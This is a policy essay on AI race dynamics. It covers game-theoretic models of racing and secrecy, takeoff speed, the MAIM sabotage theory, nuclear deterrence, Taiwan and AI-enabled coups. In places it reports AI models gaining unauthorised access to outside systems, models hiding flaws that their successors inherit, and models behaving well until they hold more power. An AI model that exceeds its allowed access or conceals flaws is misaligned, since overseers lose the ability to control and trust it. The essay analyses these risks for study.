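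If nobody knows any team's ability, even their own, all the teams choose the same level of caution, s. A team that cuts its caution by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose full caution, s = 1.

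If each team knows only its own ability, the equilibrium is s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risks than stronger ones.

If everyone knows everything, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. To overtake a leader with caution s, the runner-up has to cut its own caution to just below s − Δ, which is also what winning that way would be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore raise its caution to Δ/e before the runner-up would gain by overtaking it. At e = 1, this limit equals the leader's lead, Δ.

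Suppose there are two teams, μ is 2 and e is 1. Team A has an ability of 1.4 and team B has 1.1.

- If neither knows anything, both choose full caution, and A wins with no risk.
- If each knows its own ability, A chooses 0.7 and B chooses 0.55. A wins with a 30% chance of disaster.
- If both know both abilities, A can afford a caution of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

If B's ability were only 0.2, public knowledge would help, because A would see that it was far ahead and choose full caution. Without that knowledge, A would still choose 0.7.

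Averaging over all the abilities that teams might have gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. But more teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. For example, when the importance of ability (μ) is 5 and enmity (e) is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

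Surprisingly, knowledge tends to raise the danger, which would count in favour of secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues qualify this result. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low (last row of the table), and secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. The "nobody knows" column also has little practical use, because a company that tests its models every week can't stay ignorant of its own ability.

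There is some evidence that people behave roughly as the model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. But in another model, from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

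### Does secrecy make a race safer?

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its version, a team's chance of beating its rival is 1/(1 + e^(−mk)), where k is the team's lead in score and m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.3, a team wins 57% of the time if m is 1, 86% if m is 6 and almost always if m is 20.

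With public knowledge, states that find they are far apart compete less, but states that find they are close cut their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the drop in competition has the stronger effect unless small leads nearly decide the race. In the case they plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6.

This is only a partial defence of openness. A fast takeoff could well be a decisive race, because a small lead in time grows into a large lead in ability. The argument for secrecy is therefore stronger in a fast takeoff than in an ordinary technology race.

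However, both models assume that every team knows there is a race and knows the range of abilities its rivals might have. Governments have been badly wrong about both. Leo Szilard had kept his idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret for years, but in 1939 he helped Einstein warn President Roosevelt because he feared a German bomb. Germany gave up on a crash programme in 1942. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein as later saying that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail.

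The imaginary "missile gap" that misled Daniel Ellsberg also led the United States to build missiles faster. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". A similar mistake may have helped drive the Soviet biological weapons programme of the 1970s. Soviet officials assumed the United States was cheating on the treaty banning such weapons, but it had already closed its own programme.

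These cases show that ignorance about a rival can start a race, but they are weaker evidence that accurate information will stop one. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States had about 40 long-range missiles when it discovered in 1961 that there was no missile gap, and more than 1,000 by 1965. Most of the build-up therefore came after the discovery, when the programme already had budgets and factories, and careers depended on it. Ignorance can also make a government complacent, as when the CIA expected the first Soviet bomb four years later than it came.

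Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms that can respond to each other over time and would each stop if the other did. If each immediately sees the other stop, neither goes beyond a certain level of risk, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If each finds out only after a long delay, both may race until disaster strikes. Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), finds that restraint is harder when firms hide their internal models for a fixed period, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This finding is a direct argument against long periods of secret internal deployment.

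But more openness isn't always better in these models. When firms trust each other only moderately, quicker detection can tempt each one to wait for the other to stop first.

Safety warnings can also speed up a race, because a company that announces a dangerous ability reveals that it has a model with that ability. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a rival that sometimes speeds up after such a warning. The most advanced companies have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. Rewarding companies for warnings can make the race worse. Over a wide range of cases, doubling the total benefit a company gets from warning doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one provokes the rival, so the rival is provoked into speeding up four times as often. A confidential channel for warnings reduces the provocation. If a company's only reason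 to warn is to prevent a shared accident, its voluntary warnings still reduce overall risk in the model, even though some of them speed up the rival.

What rivals know about each other probably matters more than how much they know. Developers are reassured to learn that a rival has stopped or never started, but not that it is two weeks behind. A developer could therefore keep its test scores and methods secret but let inspectors confirm that it has paused.

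### What speed adds

A fast takeoff would be dangerous even without a rival. Suppose a company takes six months to build a new generation of AI and six weeks to review its safety thoroughly. If progress becomes ten times as fast, a generation takes 18 days, so the company will have built two more by the time the review is finished. It can either wait for the review and lose most of the added speed, or go ahead without the results.

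The developer could also have AI systems do the review. Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and say that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee. People who no longer do the research also lose the expertise to notice when something is wrong with it. If the reviewing model came from the same training process as the model under review, it might have the same blind spots or unwanted goals.

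A model that does AI research could also pass its flaws on to its successor, deliberately or not, because it helps to write the successor's training data, design its tests and grade it. Suppose each generation has a 2% chance of acquiring a serious hidden flaw, which all its successors inherit. After ten generations, there is an 18% chance that the current model has one. If reviewers have a 50% chance of catching an existing flaw in each generation, that figure stays at about 2%. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether the checks still work at high speed and whether the checkers are independent of the models they check.

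### The case that a race can be safe

People who favour racing have a good answer to some of this. They say a developer can "cash in" part of its lead to be more cautious, a phrase Rendall and colleagues quote from Aschenbrenner.

In a hypothetical race, a developer thinks it is three months ahead of its rival, but its true lead could be anything from zero to six months, with every value equally likely. Its system has a 40% chance of causing a disaster if launched at once, and each month of safety work halves that risk. A rival that overtakes it would launch immediately, with the full 40% risk. The developer values a rival's safe success at half of its own (an enmity of 0.5).

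| Months spent on caution | Risk from its own system | Chance the rival overtakes | Overall chance of disaster | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0% | 40% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 20% | 17% | 23% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 10% | 33% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 5% | 50% | 23% | 0.63 |

The developer would do best to spend about a month on caution, though two months would be safer for everyone else. A third month would increase the overall danger, because the careless rival would become more likely to win. This is the best argument for having a lead, and it is also a reason to know how large the lead is. If the developer were certain it had a three-month lead, it could spend almost all of that time on safety and reduce the risk to about 5%.

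A lead does little for safety unless researchers already know how they would use the extra time. If each month removed only a tenth of the remaining risk, the developer would do best to launch at once.

AI could make that time more productive. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems, working on their own, found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had. If AI speeds up safety work as much as everything else, a faster takeoff doesn't leave safety further behind. An equal speedup seems plausible for problems where a computer can check the answer, but less so for judging whether a model has hidden goals. If AI did 80% of safety work ten times as fast and people did the rest at their old pace, safety work overall would go only about 3.6 times as fast.

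Developers also have a strong commercial incentive to fix failures that customers can see, since customers won't keep paying for agents that ignore instructions. That incentive is weaker when a model behaves well until it has more power, and weaker still when a company uses a model only internally, because there are no customers to complain.

Fear of ruin should restrain companies too, but possibly not enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that can either race ahead of safety research, which advances at a fixed pace, or keep level with it. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race and 5% if they keep level. If the risk from racing is constant, the firms do better by holding back only if that risk is above 5% a year. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits. A firm that also cared about the harm a disaster would do to everyone else would stop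 racing sooner.

### What happened in 2026

The Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 wasn't the only incident of its kind. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's own models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the real internet, so these aren't simple cases of AI defying its operators. Still, a developer can go months without noticing such an incident. Anthropic's first search missed one that happened in January, and the company found it only in August. A much wider search then found no others as serious.

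Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment was unlikely. It reasoned that Anthropic's models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour would probably have shown up, and that safeguards would probably stop harm from narrower misalignment. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company had nevertheless raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

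In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

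This review was fairly quick and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. The review's main finding is worrying for a fast takeoff, because a takeoff would remove the protection that limited ability provides. Anthropic's report lists as one of its limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as it gets larger.

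In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives the clearest example of rivalry limiting outside scrutiny. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". So although METR had seen the evidence, nobody else could check its conclusions.

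None of this shows how careful the same companies would have been without competitors. Their leaders' statements may be the best evidence on that. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Some companies have since delayed work unilaterally, so competition doesn't prevent all restraint.

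### Is a rival's victory worse?

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued against racing to AGI in a 2025 paper, and again a year later with Matthew Rendall. Rendall and colleagues say that a race leaves less time to solve alignment, draws money and people away from safety research, and makes the United States and China less able to cooperate on that research. It also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. The winner's advantage may be short-lived, because spies could quickly erase it. The least careful developer may decide the outcome, even if most developers are careful.

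Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the conditions that would justify racing also make people more likely to lose control of AI. They think racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which would require AI to improve extremely quickly. But people are most likely to lose control of AI when it improves that quickly, and an AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its makers. Someone who expects slow progress and modest military effects can reject this argument, but has much less reason to race.

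The strongest reply is that one side holding back doesn't remove the danger. If a rival will build superintelligence regardless, and would be less careful and more oppressive, the side that holds back gives up its influence over safety and gets little in return. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could let a dictatorship rule permanently. Rendall and colleagues accept that this fear is reasonable, but point out that his plan depends on the United States treating safety as an important goal once it is ahead. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment.

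The payoffs in the 2013 model help show where the disagreement lies. In one example, a leading state values a rival's safe victory at only 0.1 (an enmity of 0.9) and has a 70% chance of winning if both sides behave alike. Careful development carries a 20% risk of disaster, and racing carries a 50% risk. If the leader is careful while its rival races, the rival wins and the leader's payoff is 0.05. If both race, the leader's payoff is about 0.37, so a leader that expects its rival to race should race too.

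However, the leader gets 0.58 if both are careful, which is also better than the 0.50 it would get by sprinting past a careful rival. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. On these numbers, that seems true of the leader but not necessarily of the laggard. Mutual caution gives the laggard only 0.30, because it will probably lose, whereas sprinting alone would give it 0.50. If enmity fell to 0.5, mutual caution would be worth 0.52 to the laggard, just enough to make it hold back. A leader that wants restraint may therefore have to find a way to catch its rival cheating and also make losing less frightening for it, for instance by promising a share of the benefits.

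## Would a rival sabotage or attack the leading project?

A state that is losing the race and doesn't trust the leader's promises can also try to stop the leader. If it expects the leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage, it may want to act before that happens.

### Why would a state attack early?

War destroys things that both sides want, so both would usually prefer some peaceful bargain. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that one reason states fail to reach such a bargain is the commitment problem. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise to be generous later, but nobody will be able to hold it to that promise, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that major wars typically begin when the strongest military power expects a steep decline.

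Suppose two states share something worth 10 a year for ten years. If they stay at peace and split it equally, each gets 50 in total. But after the first year the leader might gain a decisive advantage and take everything from then on, leaving its rival with 5 instead of 50. If the rival goes to war at once, it has an even chance of taking the full 100, so war is worth 50 on average, minus the losses from fighting. It could also try sabotage, which would involve smaller losses.

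| What the rival does | Cost to the rival | What it achieves | Worthwhile if the chance of a decisive advantage is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 10 | Even chance of taking everything | 22% |
| War | 30 | Even chance of taking everything | 67% |
| War | 45 or more | Even chance of taking everything | Never |
| Sabotage | 2 | Half the time, ends the leader's project for good | 9% |
| Sabotage | 2 | Always delays the leader by one year | 40% |

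On these numbers, a state would turn to sabotage long before it went to war, provided the sabotage did lasting damage. Most wars between great powers fall in the "never" row because of nuclear weapons.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a rival would feel its survival was at stake only if it believed three things: that AI can give a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use that advantage to crush the rival. If a rival thought each of these had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the combined chance would be 12.5%. In the example, that is too low for the rival to go to war but high enough for it to attempt the more effective kind of sabotage.

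One suggestion is that the United States could make itself less threatening by limiting its own freedom of action, for instance by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow. But an aggressive government would make the same promises and break them once it was dominant. Even a sincere government might change its mind or lose an election.

China may not want to attack. Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that it might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. A state with that plan would want to spy on the leading project rather than sabotage it, because sabotage would damage the technology it hoped to copy.

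### Could superintelligence defeat a nuclear deterrent?

A state has much less reason to attack early if its nuclear weapons would still protect it from a superintelligent rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists several ways that AI might remove this protection. It might find submarines, track mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike.

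Fearon doubts it in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. A disarming strike depends on thousands of steps going right, and nobody can rehearse it all. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 hidden weapons, and the chances are independent, it has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. At 99.9% each, this rises to 90%, but the attacker could not know that its systems were that reliable.

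The defender can also respond by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or moving submarines into Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy ships can't follow. Against a perfect missile shield, it could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. Fearon argues more broadly that nuclear weapons already let a weak state deter a strong one. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and would still do so if its opponent became richer or cleverer.

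A fast takeoff somewhat weakens this argument, because many of these countermeasures take years and the defender might have only months. But the attacker's new sensors and interceptors would also take years to build, and Fearon expects a delay between an AI's idea for a weapon and a working version. Cyberattacks are the main exception because they need no factories, but Fearon thinks an attack on command systems would disable a nuclear force only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or topple the government. Nuclear deterrence therefore seems likely to survive at least the first months of a takeoff.

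This doesn't remove the danger, because leaders act on what they believe. Mueller's chapter argues that beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than what AGI can do. A government could attack to stop a rival from building a weapon that would never have worked. Fear could also lead it to build riskier weapons of its own. According to Fearon, worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that carries a nuclear warhead.

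### The theory of mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the urge to attack early could keep the peace by deterring states from bidding for AI dominance. Under their theory of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), any state that makes such a bid should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished. Rivals would do this because the project could leave them at the leader's mercy if it succeeded and endanger everyone if the leader lost control of its AI.

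*Superintelligence Strategy* describes five increasingly severe steps a rival could take. The first is spying. The second is covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. The third is open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants. The last two are missile strikes on data centres and threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Under nuclear deterrence (MAD), a state retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM it strikes first to stop a project it fears. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, use this difference to answer critics who say that the victim of a cyberattack may not know whom to blame. They argue that a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out.

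Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They also recommend steps to maintain it, so Wildeford and Delaney ask in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* whether the theory is a prediction or a proposal. A commenter on their article replied that it is both. As a prediction, it requires a rival to see the leading project, recognise the dangerous moment, disable the project and keep the conflict limited.

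### Can outsiders see a takeoff?

Outsiders can easily see when a country is building large data centres because they show up in satellite images and use a lot of power. Many companies are also easy to spy on. Hendrycks and colleagues say an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most of them.

Activity inside the data centres is much harder to see. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, AI gets better on the same chips, so the buildings and their power use could look roughly the same to a satellite before and during it. There might be indirect signs. A company might divert chips from serving customers, making its public models slower or more expensive, or wait longer to release new ones, and its researchers might stop publishing. But each of these has an innocent explanation, such as a chip shortage or a delayed product.

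Even people with access find it hard to measure a speed-up. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR could only estimate the speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times. A foreign agency would probably have less complete information, though a well-placed spy could watch for longer than METR did.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, by Jason Ross Arnold, warns that a state could miss a real breakthrough, or could mistake normal work for a threat and sabotage it. False alarms could easily be more common than missed breakthroughs. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an intelligence explosion is under way, and a warning sign appears in 90% of cases when there is an explosion and 10% of cases when there is none. If the sign appears, the chance of a real explosion is only about 32%.

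Secrecy makes this worse because the measures that protect model weights from theft also hide the project from a rival that only wants reassurance. In 1940 Soviet scientists correctly inferred that the United States had a bomb project when fission research stopped appearing in journals, but a government that drew a similar conclusion from a rival's silence today could be wrong.

### When would a rival act?

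Hendrycks and colleagues' main red line is an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research that runs without people. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, argues that this line is too late and too unclear. A state that waits until AI systems are designing their successors has almost no margin for error. But developers reach that point in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. They may not be aiming for it, since making a model better at programming in general also makes it better at AI research.

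Anthropic's figures support this objection. The share of its research that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, and it's hard to say at what percentage a rival should have struck.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines needn't be exact. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how devastating it would have to be, but no one has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. This is a fair point about deterrence in general, but a rival might not know that a company had automated its research, whereas people would know at once if the grid went down.

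They also reject Abecassis's worry that a recursion could take only days or weeks, because most projections range from months to years, which they consider plenty of time to respond. But Forethought's simulations give about a 40% chance of three years' progress in four months. A rival that took four months to notice, check its information, agree on a response and prepare it could then face a leader with three years' more progress. To act sooner, the rival would need to plant its sabotage tools in advance. If the leader discovered them, they would look like preparations for an attack, even if the rival had planted them only as a precaution.

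MIRI would set the red line earlier, at something outsiders can see, such as producing advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. That line would be easier to monitor but would forbid much more, including work both governments want for ordinary economic reasons.

### Would sabotage work?

Abecassis thinks sabotage would usually slow a project down without ending it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they can go back to an earlier saved copy if someone corrupts it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the AI war games Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, and both carry on at a slower pace.

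Missiles would do more damage, but the leader could replace its chips while production continued. Dean forecast that the leading company's stock of chips would grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, if deliveries stayed on schedule, a developer that lost half its chips would be back to its old total in about four months, and one that lost all of them in about seven. Copies of the weights would probably survive elsewhere. A strike might therefore set the leader back about half a year, enough to erase a six-month lead but not to prevent superintelligence.

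Centralisation makes the damage from an attack worse. Several companies with scattered data centres present many targets, while a merged project in new, purpose-built facilities presents a few obvious ones. Hendrycks and colleagues argue against a Manhattan Project for AI on these grounds, since satellites could easily spot a compound in the desert and missiles could reach it. Building it underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. However, the companies' chips would stay in their existing buildings for some time after a merger, so the project would be politically conspicuous well before its hardware was in one or a few places.

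Even reliable sabotage might not deter anyone. In a 2025 commentary for RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that a state which halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful because the state would have to divert money from research to defence and might choose less alarming methods. That is plausible, but slowing a race is a much weaker effect than deterring states from starting one.

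### Would the conflict stay limited?

A state can strengthen its threat by escalating, but this risks a larger war. Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a Chinese attack on American AI would be risky even without missiles. The United States could also make the sabotage threat less believable by promising massive retaliation.

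Mueller observes that small acts of sabotage are easier to hide than large ones but tend to achieve less. This seems to be the main weakness in MAIM. An attack quiet enough to avoid a war would probably only delay the leader, while one big enough to stop the leader could start a war. Some attacks may fall in between, such as a cyberattack that destroys a large share of the leader's chips without casualties, but no state has shown that it can do this.

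Training runs sometimes fail for no obvious reason, so sabotage could pass for an accident, and a leader expecting sabotage might blame a rival for its own bug. Speed and automation add to the risk. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, warns in his chapter of the collection of a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to one another faster than people can intervene. He adds that nuclear deterrence became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and military contacts, while AI could change the balance within weeks or months.

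The attacker also doesn't have to be the runner-up. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' models. Such a country has nuclear weapons but no AI project worth sabotaging, so MAIM's threat of retaliatory sabotage wouldn't restrain it.

Hendrycks and Khoja say much of this criticism is about racing to superintelligence, which would create a risk of war even if nobody had named the situation MAIM. They are right, and if states are going to consider sabotage anyway, it is better for them to discuss its limits beforehand. But that discussion doesn't make the result stable, and their own best version of MAIM includes inspection, which would need the cooperation that sabotage is supposed to replace.

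Researchers also disagree about whether AI projects should be easy to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, just as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead proposes making the American AI industry more resilient so that an attack on it would achieve little. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience is the better choice if the main danger is a panicked attack on a fairly harmless project, but if the project itself is the main danger, resilience removes a means of stopping it that the rest of the world might need.

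### How likely is a preventive attack?

Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range of estimates and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND at the low end. Burdette, Mueller and others wrote the 2025 article *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the variables that make a preventive attack more or less tempting. The newsletter Import AI sums up the answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". According to the newsletter, telling officials how much AI could change the world helps them prepare, but it may also convince them that they can't let a rival get there first. Players in RAND's "Two Moonshots" war game reacted in much this way.

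### Would faster progress be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, takes the most unusual position in the Perry World House and RAND collection. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI, when no state knows how far its rivals have got. Faster development would shorten this period, giving governments fewer chances to misjudge each other as Washington and Moscow repeatedly did between 1945 and 1962. Once AGI arrived, it could help leaders predict how an opponent would interpret a blockade or a threat.

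Kreps's argument depends on visibility as much as speed. She assumes that governments and rival companies can follow progress through published tests, computing capacity and disclosures about models. If the takeoff happens inside a few closed projects, it will be short, but nobody outside will be able to follow it. Rivals who think the leader might be pulling years ahead within a month could be more frightened than they would be by a decade of slow, uncertain progress.

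Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous because competitors will cut corners and governments will have too little time to understand what is happening. He also expected faster progress than Kreps, who put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Events in 2026 were much closer to his timetable, which leaves less time to build the openness that Kreps's argument requires.

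### Taiwan

Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. A rival that wanted to stop American AI could cut off the supply of chips instead of attacking data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block the supply chain for months or years. China would lose chips too, but American export controls have already restricted its access to the best ones, so it has less to lose.

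A blockade would stop new chips from arriving but leave the leader with those it already has, and a software-driven intelligence explosion could run on them. China would therefore have to act well before the takeoff, when it would be least sure that one was coming. Once a takeoff had begun, a blockade would help mainly if China also struck data centres, because the leader could not replace the chips it lost, but doing both would mean a major war.

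A war that began for reasons unrelated to AI could also lead to attacks on AI industries. Mueller notes that if China attacked or blockaded Taiwan, either side might then hit the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions. AI could also make an attack on Taiwan more tempting. Fearon suggests that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in such an attack, though he expects AI will usually favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves to cross ground.

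The Cairo Review argues that treating AI as a race with a single winner makes conflict between the United States and China more likely, possibly over Taiwan. Taiwan was a flashpoint long before concern about AI chips, so AI is probably an additional reason for a war there, not the main one. Building chip factories in America would make attacking Taiwan a less effective way to stop American AI, but it might also make the United States less willing to defend the island.

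### Attacks and threats in 2026

States began attacking data centres in 2026, although not to prevent an intelligence explosion. In March, during Iran's war with the United States, drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged one in Bahrain. Apps and digital services in the Emirates went down. In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and other American technology companies operating in the region. In July, they said they had destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, which CNBC couldn't verify (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). Some of the damage to customers' data was permanent, according to a September report (Tangermann, 2026, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*).

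Iran seems to have had ordinary wartime motives. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes the strikes as part of a strategy to answer American military strength with economic pain. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the sites became targets because they also served the American military. The attacks show that a much weaker state can reach large data centres, and that an attacker can treat a company's buildings as part of its home government's war effort. They are poor evidence about whether China or the United States would strike the other's home territory, since Iran was already at war and hit sites in third countries.

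The clearest public discussion of a preventive attack on an AI project comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its August 2026 report, *Superpowers and AGI*, recommended that American officials use a practice scenario to work out when and how they might intervene to keep China from building AGI. Jacob Stokes, the former White House official who wrote it, told an online event that agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify military strikes on Chinese data centres, according to a *South China Morning Post* report quoted in ludditus's *Look who wants to start another war!*. The CNAS report also says AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, which weakens the case for risking an attack.

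This is a think tank's advice, and there is no sign that the government has adopted it. Still, it fits Copeland's theory that the dominant power strikes when it fears decline. Most writers on MAIM imagine China attacking an American project, but the United States has more to lose from being overtaken and stronger forces to prevent it. If Chinese planners took the advice seriously, they would have good reason to scatter or hide their data centres, which would make it harder for American intelligence to tell whether China was racing at all.

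## Who would hold power, and is one project worse than several?

Whoever controls a leading AI project could use it against their own country's citizens as well as foreign rivals, and might need far less help than earlier rulers did.

### Why rulers need other people

A president who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers to hold the streets, officials to carry out orders and engineers to keep the power on, and any of them can refuse. The coup by Soviet hardliners in August 1991 collapsed in three days, partly because an elite KGB unit wouldn't storm the Russian parliament building. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, members of parliament got past the troops and voted it down within hours. The Constitutional Court later credited this partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

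Suppose an illegal order works only if all 20 commanders obey it, and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, there is a 12% chance that all of them obey. If machines that always obey replace 18 of them, the chance rises to 81%. Real commanders watch one another, so both refusal and obedience can spread, but replacing commanders with machines still leaves fewer people who could block the order by refusing.

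*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to replace soldiers, officials and other workers would weaken this check. The effect would continue after a coup. Strikes hurt a government because it needs the strikers' work, and dictators have to keep their generals happy because they can't run an army alone. A ruler with an AI workforce would have much less reason to bargain with workers or generals.

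Robots and drones take time to build, so a takeoff driven by software would leave most soldiers and police human for a while. AI would replace researchers and office staff sooner, including many of the people who might notice an illegal plan and report it. But AI could also make illegal orders harder to carry out if developers reliably trained military AI to refuse them, because nobody could sway it with bribes or threats to family, as they can with human soldiers. A lot would depend on who writes the AI's instructions and who can change them.

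### Three ways to seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a small group could use AI to take over a country. The most direct is to make AI systems loyal to a leader instead of the law. A head of state could demand this openly, perhaps arguing that an enemy's automated forces leave no time for legal review. An arms race would make that argument easier to accept. Secrecy would help, though, by stopping legislators and judges from reading the systems' instructions.

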